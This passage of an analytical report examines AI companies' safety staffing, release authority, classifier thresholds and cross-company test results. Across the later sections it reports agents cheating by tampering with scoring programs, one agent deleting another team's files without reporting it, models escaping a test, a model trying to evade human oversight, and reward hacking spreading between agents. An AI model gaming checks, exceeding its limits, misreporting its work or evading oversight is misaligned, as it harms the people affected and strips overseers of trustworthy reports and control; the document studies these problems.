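With these invented figures, there is a strong argument against reporting every user a system flags. The argument is weaker in this case because employees had read the messages and some wanted to call the police. Whether the decision was right also depends on what she wrote. British Columbia alleges that she used ChatGPT to plan the attack, while OpenAI accuses plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively. A federal judge has refused to keep all of the conversations sealed, so outsiders may eventually be able to judge for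 themselves.

The word "imminent" is also a problem because someone who plans an attack over many months may not meet the threshold until shortly before it, and by then the company may have closed the account and lost sight of the user. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI did not detect until the police had released her name, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's court filing describes her complaining about updates from autumn 2025, which suggests that she kept using ChatGPT for months after the ban. OpenAI carried out the ban, but it was a superficial safety feature in her case because it did not keep her off the product.

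Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI argues it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of the user's prompts and suggested professional help more than 500 times. If the defendant's figures are right, the model's refusals often worked. The pattern of refusals might also have justified another human review, which refusing each message separately could not provide.

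Altman apologised to the town in April 2026 for the "harm and irreversible loss" it had suffered. Nobody can know whether calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting eight months later. A company that wants to keep a high threshold for contacting the police could still look harder for new accounts opened by people it has banned for violence. It could also ask threat-assessment specialists to review cases its staff disagree about.

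### Adult content at OpenAI

OpenAI's policy on erotic content began with a decision to accept a commercial loss. In 2020 its model powered Replika, an app in which people create AI companions, and sexual exchanges were common. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others thought Replika's use of the model was risky, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later told the Times that some of the harm to chatbot users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

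In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI intended to ask a new council of outside experts how this might affect users' well-being. So the company announced the plan before hearing from the council. The experts could still improve the details, but if they opposed the whole idea, the company would have to withdraw the plan publicly.

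The argument for letting adults choose is reasonable, since a general ban restricts many people who would come to no harm. But it depends on OpenAI being able to tell adults from children, and the company's age prediction was still slow to do this in 2026. It also does not resolve Krueger's concern about adults who become dependent on a companion.

### Launches that never happened

Court records give a skewed sample of executives' decisions. People usually sue after something has gone wrong, and their lawyers look for documents that help the case. A cancelled launch injures nobody, so no court orders the company to hand over the emails about it. Settlements can also stop more evidence from coming out. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, were expected to testify in a federal trial that a group of states had brought against Meta. PBS reports that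 the two sides settled just after Mosseri started testifying.

Some bad decisions are also never discovered. If a change makes a chatbot's advice slightly worse for millions of people, perhaps none of them will notice, let alone sue. The known cases therefore show how executives can weaken a product's safety, but there is no way to tell from them how often this happens.

The New Mexico lawsuit revealed one cancelled launch that the public would probably never have heard about otherwise. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified about an internal Meta report from June 2025 on tests of an unreleased chatbot. The chatbot failed 66.8% of the time in scenarios involving child sexual exploitation and 54.8% of the time on prompts about suicide and self-harm. Meta said it halted the release after seeing the results. Unlike McCoy's figures, Meta's explanation does not come from sworn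 testimony, but a working safety test should lead to this kind of decision.

OpenAI also seems to have put safety ahead of popularity, at least at first, when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The new default model flattered users less and pushed back against delusions, and some people complained that it felt cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four people with access to OpenAI's internal messages. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI then let customers choose a friendlier personality. The company describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and argues that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. The Times' account does not establish whether OpenAI's leaders expected to lose users when they released GPT-5.

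OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 is a clearer example of executives knowingly accepting a delay, though a security incident had just given them a strong reason to act. Companies could make such decisions easier to study by publishing how often safety staff ask for a delay and how often they get one. They could publish these figures without revealing product secrets, and the figures would include launches that executives stopped as well as those that led to court cases.

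## What staff, money and authority do safety teams have?

A safety team needs people, computing power and time to find problems in a product, and authority to get them fixed. AI companies publish detailed reports on how their models behave but reveal very little about these resources. Much of what outsiders know comes from former employees and journalists, and some of the clearest figures date from 2023 and 2024.

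### Headcounts

In the survey for its 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked in each of their safety research teams. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI instead listed eight areas of work, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic and Meta named several teams.

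Even Z.ai's figure is hard to compare, because its team works on immediate product safety, such as classifiers and defences against users who try to trick the model, whereas the institute had also asked about long-term research. The Index's experts found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, but xAI did not answer the survey, so it may have safety staff that outsiders don't know about.

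Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that the company's staff working on the long-term risks of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one person's estimate, and it doesn't include the people who built ChatGPT's filters.

Published research is easier to count than staff or budgets. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that safety made up about 2% of AI research worldwide. But companies keep much of their work private, and a team that spends its time fixing a product may publish nothing.

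### Computing power and money

Safety researchers need computing power because many of their experiments involve training or running large models. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves.

OpenAI's promise covered only the computing power it had secured by that date, so if the company's total later grew fivefold, the team's share would fall from 20% to 4%. OpenAI also did not say how much the team would get in any one year.

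In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received its promised share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI could have argued that most of the four-year period remained. But closing the team after less than a year made the promise impossible to keep.

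The closest figure from 2026 is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. It is not comparable to the 2023 pledge, because it covers a safeguard in daily use and the pledge was for research. Because the estimate applies only to the monitored work, it also does not show what share of OpenAI's computing power goes to safety.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has made its finances easier to see. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI policy, calculates from the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion, and has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. These totals do not reveal its safety budget, but they make a lack of cash an unlikely reason for leaving a safety job unfilled. Computing power is scarcer. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more of it, and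 safety experiments may have to compete for chips with paying customers and the training of new models.

Mowshowitz also thinks that, in the filing, Anthropic plays down how much it is willing to spend on safety. A company may have good reason to do this in a document for investors, so the filing's tone is weak evidence of what Anthropic's safety teams receive.

### The people who read alarming conversations

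Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. OpenAI itself wrote in August 2025 that a "small team" reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that the company investigates such cases more deeply when there are signs of serious real-world harm, and sometimes contacts the police or other people who could help. Once it decides that a user's offence warrants a ban, it aims to revoke access immediately. That aim doesn't cover the time between the user's message and the decision. If a conversation waits for days before anyone reads it, OpenAI can meet its aim and still act too late, which would be a means-ends gap.

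A small team would struggle to review high-risk conversations by hand. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among a billion users, that would be 1.5 million people a week. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each conversation and worked 40 hours a week could read 480, so reading one from each of these users would take about 3,100 reviewers.

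OpenAI does not claim that a person reads all of these conversations, and many users would object if someone did. More reviewers would mean more strangers reading messages that people believed were private. But with a small team, the classifier has to put the most urgent cases first, because reviewers may never reach the others. OpenAI could show how well this works by publishing how long the most serious cases wait for review and how many are never read.

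Extra reviewers would not solve every problem. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages months before the shooting, so the company had enough people to notice the danger. The dispute is about who had the authority to call the police.

### Time for testing

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its main safety tests for GPT-4o into one week and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. A year later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some newer models.

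OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. This is plausible, since a computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight, but people need time to think of dangers that nobody has written a test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

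Deadlines can also make testing itself unsafe. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked other organisations. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. Independent researchers had also found security flaws at OpenAI, which the company dismissed at first. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems people report.

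The reply to these two employees is revealing because it put the release date ahead of their concern without disputing it. This is true even though executives at a large company receive many warnings, and the ones that come true are easy to pick out afterwards.

The timing of safety tests matters as well as their length. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their safety tests of its latest model after many OpenAI teams had begun using it. Such tests can protect customers, but they come too late to prevent an accident inside the company. Google DeepMind said it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests and did not mention them in the summary it published with the model. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had released the same version they tested.

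### Who can stop a release

A well-funded safety team can still lack authority. If its staff can only advise, a manager can launch the product against their advice. Authority also depends on whether the person who can delay a launch relies on that launch for their own success.

At OpenAI, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangers and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership can override the group, and the Index recommends that the company remove this power. OpenAI's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which since September 2024 has had the authority to delay a release until the company deals with safety concerns. In 2025 the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

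At Google DeepMind, the same experts could not tell which body, if any, can halt a release independently of executives. At xAI, they found no procedure that connects test results that reveal a danger to the decision to release a model, so even an excellent test may have no effect on the release.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most unusual of these arrangements. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. They elect and can remove a majority of the company's directors, but they do not approve individual models. If they thought a release too dangerous, they would have to either persuade the directors to intervene or replace them, and the model could launch before they succeeded.

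The trust's power is also limited. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He calls the trust a good governance body but not a safety body. He expects it to become more important, because it will run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left.

The trustees might not want to stop a release. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the founders believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. A trustee who shares this view could approve a risky launch because they believe it serves the mission.

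Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust is publicly known to have stopped a release. This is only weak evidence that they are powerless, because executives who expect an objection may delay a model before it reaches a vote, and a veto could be kept confidential. But the public has little reason to rely on an oversight body that never has to report its decisions.

### Influence without authority

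Most people who work on safety or ethics have no power to block anything, so they depend on persuasion. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). They found that companies usually acted only in response to outside pressure, that nobody was clearly accountable, and that decision-makers often had incentives to put other goals first. The practitioners wanted their organisations to look for problems early and to make this work part of ordinary jobs and measures of success.

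Ali and colleagues call the AI ethics staff they interviewed "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to win support for new practices inside their own companies. These staff faced three main obstacles. Companies put product launches ahead of ethical concerns. Companies also rewarded progress on numerical targets, while the benefits of ethics work were hard to quantify. Finally, frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships that staff relied on to get things done. Staff who raised a problem therefore took considerable personal risks, particularly if they came from marginalised groups.

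Software engineers have more bargaining power than most employees, but in *It's About Power*, Widder and colleagues (2023) found from 115 survey responses and 21 interviews that they, too, often felt unable to resolve their ethical concerns. Their reasons for keeping quiet included fear of losing a job or a visa. All three studies rely on volunteers, who may have been more frustrated than their colleagues, and predate the rapid growth of AI companies since 2023.

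A more recent case at OpenAI fits their findings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked heavy ChatGPT use to worse outcomes. Safety researchers considered encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break, but were unsure how hard to push the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and badly designed, and the idea lapsed for months until reports emerged of severe harm to some users.

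Even if the colleagues' criticism was fair, OpenAI could have tested the break reminder on some users instead of waiting for better evidence, because a reminder is easy to add and remove. The proposal needed a supporter in the product team, and the researchers had no formal way to demand an answer, so it could fail without any executive rejecting it.

### Resignations, dismissals and doubts

Safety staff who cannot persuade their company can resign. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several researchers who had been working on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026. Resignations draw attention to a problem, but they also remove people who understood it. They are a poor measure of opinion inside a company, because employees who are satisfied, or who disagree but stay, rarely make the news.

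In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they broke its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The researchers dispute this in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, saying they acted within the company's norms at the time.

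Two of the three had worked closely with outsiders. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, while OpenAI was still writing the rules for such work. Balesni was discussing with other companies how to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says that senior colleagues supported these discussions and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang, the third, had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove this access, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported the mistake within minutes.

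Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. A company with dangerous technology needs strict rules on confidential information, and safety researchers should not be exempt from them. But the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking even if OpenAI was justified. Korbak and colleagues say their former co-workers are now afraid to speak, and nobody knows what they are allowed to say. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing clear rules on what its researchers may share with outside evaluators. The letter asks for this, and also asks OpenAI to honour Altman's September promise to give such evaluators the kind of access employees have.

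Many employees who stay are also worried. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

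These employees know more about the unreleased models than any outsider, so their doubts deserve attention. But Axios did not say what share of the staff had these doubts, and an employee who works on one part of a model may know little about the rest. The disagreement at Anthropic extends beyond its staff. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped to create it.

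### What larger budgets would change

If every AI company published its safety headcount and budget, readers could spot a company that spent almost nothing, but they could not assume that the biggest spender had the safest product. Some safety money is never meant to change a product. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its nonprofit foundation had committed an initial $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", and would invest at least $1 billion of this within a year of March 2026. The foundation's plans include research and independent testing, which may do a great deal of good but do not add staff to the team that reads alarming conversations.

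Spending can also help indirectly. OpenAI cited the launch of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute as an example of its support for better industry standards. The institute's tests later found serious weaknesses in ChatGPT for Teens. The spending did not directly improve any feature, but the tests led OpenAI to tell parents about the waiting time for alerts.

Official headcounts also leave out safety work in other departments. The most specific objections to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o came from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which a count of safety researchers would probably exclude. A company that moves its safety specialists into product teams might appear to have cut its safety staff. The move might give the specialists more influence over what the company releases, or it might leave them answering to managers whose main goal is growth. The headcount would be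 the same either way, so a useful disclosure would also include who decides the specialists' promotions and who has to respond when they object.

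## Are weak safety features a matter of priorities or of technical difficulty?

More staff and money improve a safety feature only if someone knows how to build a better one. If nobody does, a well-intentioned company will release the same weak feature as a careless one, and critics will be wrong to blame its executives. Outsiders can rarely observe intentions, but the two explanations imply different patterns in which companies fail and how fast they recover.

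### What each explanation predicts

The case for blaming priorities is that leading AI companies train similar models with similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so one company can usually build what another with comparable resources can. If executives' choices are the main cause of weak safeguards, the quality of safeguards should vary widely among companies with similar technology, and a neglected feature should improve quickly once a scandal forces executives to pay attention to it.

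Engineers can reply that nobody fully controls what a language model learns, and that people in danger are often hard to recognise. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains part of why they are hard to recognise. A request may seem harmless alone but alarming after something the user wrote much earlier, perhaps in a different conversation. A model that treats every ambiguous request as a warning sign will overreact in ordinary chats. If technical difficulty is the main cause of weak safety features, we would expect every company to fail in similar ways, and even those that try hard to make slow progress.

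Competition could weaken safeguards even if every executive wanted strong ones. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to delay a model for extra testing. Each gains 3 if both delay and 2 if neither does. If only one delays, it gains 1 and its rival gains 4. Each company gains more by releasing immediately, whatever the other does, so both release and gain 2 when they could have gained 3. If competition works this way, we would expect well-meaning companies to weaken their safeguards at about the same time and to welcome a rule that binds all of them.

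Some safety features that seem weak may reflect a defensible choice. An alert system that catches nearly every crisis has to examine many private conversations, and will tell some parents things their children had good reason to keep from them. A strict filter blocks nurses and novelists along with the people it is meant to stop. A company that accepts a weaker feature for these reasons should be able to explain the choice openly, and should also respect privacy and freedom in its other products, even where that costs money.

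### Why most alerts can be false

Crises, like planned attacks, are rare, so even a good classifier can flag more people wrongly than correctly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning. Among 1,000,000 users, that would be 1,500 people. If a classifier caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly. The number of users and the classifier's rates are invented for illustration.

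True alarms: 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350

False alarms: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

Share of alerts that are right: 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) = 0.12, or 12%

The classifier classifies 99% of users correctly, but nearly nine in ten of its alerts are false. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A classifier usually gives each conversation a score, and the company decides how high the score must be to trigger an alert. The table shows how the result might change as the company raises that threshold. All the figures are invented, and the second row is the example above.

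| Threshold | At-risk users caught | Other users wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 3% | 1,455 | 29,955 | 5% |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 1,050 | 1,997 | 34% |
| Very high | 50% | 0.05% | 750 | 499 | 60% |

The system misses 45 people at risk with the low threshold and 750 with the very high one. Moving the threshold only trades missed cases against false alerts. A classifier that caught 90% of people at risk and was still right in half of its alerts would have to be better than this one, wrongly flagging only about one in 740 of the other users.

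This arithmetic is a good reason not to call a parent or the police every time a classifier flags someone. It is a much weaker reason not to show a crisis hotline number, because a false alarm then takes a few seconds of the user's time, although people may learn to ignore a number they see too often. A company can set a low threshold for showing the number and a high one for making the call.

The company can also check flags before acting on them. Suppose a second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones. That leaves 1,215 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so 71% of alerts are right. The company has to carry out 11,335 checks per million users, and it wrongly dismisses another 135 people in crisis. But it removes most of the false alarms without improving the original classifier, so the accuracy of alerts depends partly on what the company is willing to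 spend. The school apps whose staff phone a guardian within 15 minutes pay people to make such checks.

Rarity is also a poor excuse for missing an explicit disclosure. Among teenagers who write plainly that they intend to kill themselves, far more than 0.15% are at risk, so a much larger share of alerts would be correct. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that it had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had rated the content as less serious than it was. It said it was adjusting the thresholds. At least some of these failures therefore came from a setting that the company could change, though doing so would cause more false alarms.

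### Fast repairs and slow ones

Companies can fix some weaknesses as soon as they decide to, without doing any research. Meta removed its permission for romantic chats with children after a reporter asked about it, and OpenAI took two days to decide to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

In September 2025, after reports of severe harm to some users, OpenAI announced a 120-day plan to improve its response to users in distress. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI was beginning to send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI said that these models applied its safety guidelines more consistently. It already had the models, so this improvement depended on deciding to use them and to pay for the extra computing.

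By late October OpenAI had also retrained ChatGPT's default model. The company compared the new model with the 15 August version on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations for each topic.

| Topic | Acceptable answers, August version | Acceptable answers, October version |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% |

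The model's score on OpenAI's tests rose from 27% to 92% in about ten weeks, which suggests that the earlier weakness was due more to a lack of attention than to technical limits. But OpenAI used the same definitions of a good answer to train the model and to score it, so the model may have improved more on the tests than in real conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about what a good answer is, so no developer could satisfy them all.

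Progress was slower on dangers that emerge gradually. In August 2025 OpenAI was already researching how to make ChatGPT respond safely when a user expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another. In May 2026 it described a solution in which a separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI reports that the whole set of updates improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, but by only 16% for harm to others. It does not give the rates before or after, so ChatGPT may still fail often in these cases.

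When Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens that autumn, about a quarter of the answers that needed a crisis resource still lacked one. The sequence fits a mixture of low priority and technical difficulty. OpenAI seems to have neglected the problem at first, made large gains once it paid attention, and then reached cases that any developer would find difficult.

### Companies on the same test

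Comparisons between companies are most useful when all the models are given the same test. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes such a test for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and measures how often they cheat, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report this. Developers train their models not to cheat, so the results give an idea of how well that training works, although cheating is not itself a failed safety feature.

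Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, and the table shows nine of the models. The others include four that anyone can download, which cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists downloadable models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst.

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
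|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%, though it may explain some of the small gaps near the top. Gray Swan's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone is 1.2% to 7.8%.

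The priorities explanation predicts such large differences, but the rates for Google's models vary almost as much as those in the whole table. Google's leaders were responsible for both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a general attitude to safety cannot explain the gap between them. Age may explain part of it, since Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation. Anthropic's rate also fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

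Size and price may matter too. Google's Flash models are built to be fast and cheap, and a smaller model may be worse at following the intention behind an instruction. But OpenAI's Sol is cheaper than Astra and cheated almost as rarely, so a cheaper model doesn't necessarily cheat often. Google may have given the Flash model less safety training, or the same training may have worked less well on it, and the scores are compatible with both explanations.

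The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's separate test of resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. A company may put a lot of work into preventing one danger and little into preventing another, so a single score is a poor guide to its overall priorities.

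Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter also chaired the OpenAI committee that can delay a release. These interests are a reason for caution about OpenAI's first place. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, has a written policy on conflicts of interest and publishes detailed results. But it keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

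### Failures that every company shares

Other tests support the difficulty explanation. The British government's AI Security Institute checked whether models cheated in its tests of hacking ability by breaking the task's rules or going beyond its limits. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the institute tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute used an automated monitor to check the record of each run, and warns that the monitor may have missed some cases.

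The security company Dreadnode found even more cheating when it gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions (Kouremetis, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). With the ordinary instructions, all but one of the models cheated, and 37.1% of apparent successes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. A strict warning reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. A developer can add such a warning with almost no effort, so much of the problem was easy to prevent. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating despite the warning, so the rest of the problem was not easy to prevent.

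The warning seemed to increase cheating in four models. However, the study's 1,518 runs equal 22 models × 23 tasks × 3 sets of instructions, so each model attempted each task only once under each set. With only 23 runs per model under each set, a small rise in one model could easily be chance.

Earlier audits had found far less cheating on hacking tasks. The American standards agency NIST detected it in 0.3% of the records it examined, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. NIST cautions that its figures show what its detection tool found and are not an absolute claim about any model. The rates are also not directly comparable, because 0.3% is a share of all records and 37.1% is a share of successes. A company that scores 1% on one test may therefore be no better than one that scores 10% on another.

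A model's behaviour also depends on its surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A model can therefore look safe when tested alone but behave much worse in a product that combines many agents.

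These studies show that cheating is a problem for nearly all developers, but they do not show that progress has to be slow. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks. This is OpenAI's own measurement, but Gray Swan's test also found an improvement between Anthropic's two Opus models.

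Safeguards against deliberate misuse also differ widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of four companies' models by the nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that companies with weaker safeguards could adopt defences their competitors already use.

### Competition as a cause

A launch in September 2026 shows the competitive pressure on companies. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, OpenAI claimed at the launch that GPT-6 Astra had passed its main rival, Anthropic, and acknowledged that the model still sometimes tries to evade human oversight. If OpenAI had waited until it solved this problem, Anthropic might have kept the lead. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have waited if it had no rivals.

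Changes that several companies make together are better evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, and Anthropic explained its revision partly by what its competitors might do. Medical disclaimers also declined across companies. Companies can make similar changes for other reasons, though. They may all have decided that better answers need fewer warnings, or discovered at about the same time that their tests could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

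OpenAI and Anthropic had the agents that cheated least, even though they compete intensely with each other. A likely reason is that customers notice this kind of failure. A business that lets an agent work on its files wants it not to delete the wrong ones, so reliability helps to win sales. Competition is more likely to weaken protections for people who aren't customers. For example, a woman whose photograph someone else edits with Grok did not choose the product and cannot punish xAI by switching to another one.

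### When a weaker safeguard is a reasonable choice

Strict safeguards can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack. Axios reports that the company ran into the guardrails of leading American models and instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. A filter that blocks requests about cyberattacks may block the victim as well as the attacker, and a determined attacker can switch to another model.

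Privacy can justify a weaker safeguard too. ChatGPT might detect more danger if OpenAI kept every worrying remark, but the company would then hold a permanent record of its users' worst moments. OpenAI says it keeps its safety summaries only for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious concern. It probably misses some warning signs as a result, but many users would accept that for more privacy.

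Respect for adults' freedom to choose is another reason to make a safety feature optional. OpenAI's September 2025 plan would let users add a trusted contact. If OpenAI contacted a relative without asking, it might reach more people in danger, but some users would stop confiding in the chatbot, and a few would have good reason to fear that relative. Leaving the decision to the user is reasonable for an adult and much less so for a 13-year-old.

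These reasons are also convenient for companies, because a weaker safeguard is often cheaper and annoys fewer customers. One check is whether the company explains the trade-off to the people who rely on the safeguard. If OpenAI has chosen not to alert parents to some first disclosures because it wants to protect teenagers' privacy, it could say so on the page where parents switch the alerts on. Another check is whether the reason fits the feature. Privacy does not justify Grok making humiliating pictures of people who have refused consent, and the risk of wrongful refusals does not explain why a platform fails to label AI videos.

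The conflict can also be smaller than a company fears. When OpenAI tested its safety summaries in everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without them.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A table of thresholds like the invented one above, but with real figures, would settle many of these arguments. Clinicians could label a large set of conversations, and several companies could run their classifiers on it and publish how many crises each one catches and how many other users it wrongly flags at each threshold. If one company's classifier did much worse than the others at every threshold, the company probably invested too little. If they all did badly, the problem is hard. If a classifier worked well but the company had set the threshold so high that it missed half the crises, the weakness would come from the company's choice of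 threshold, which it could defend or change.

A company could also record when staff first reported a weakness, when someone began to work on it and when a fix reached users. A long wait before work began would suggest low priority, while a long period of well-funded work without success would suggest difficulty. For tests such as Gray Swan's, researchers could compare models of similar age and price, and repeat the comparison with each new generation. This would show whether a company's weak results come from one cheap model or from everything it releases.

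The effect of competition is harder to isolate because companies are rarely free of it. This is easiest when one company is well ahead or when all companies have to follow the same rule. If a company still releases a product without adequate safeguards in those conditions, pressure from rivals does not explain the decision.

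## Does pressure from regulators and courts make safety work more substantial?

A lawsuit or a legal duty can give a company a reason to protect people even when doing so doesn't attract customers. From August 2025, American families, senators and regulators pressed chatbot companies to protect minors. Within six months, OpenAI had launched parental controls and age prediction, and Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters.

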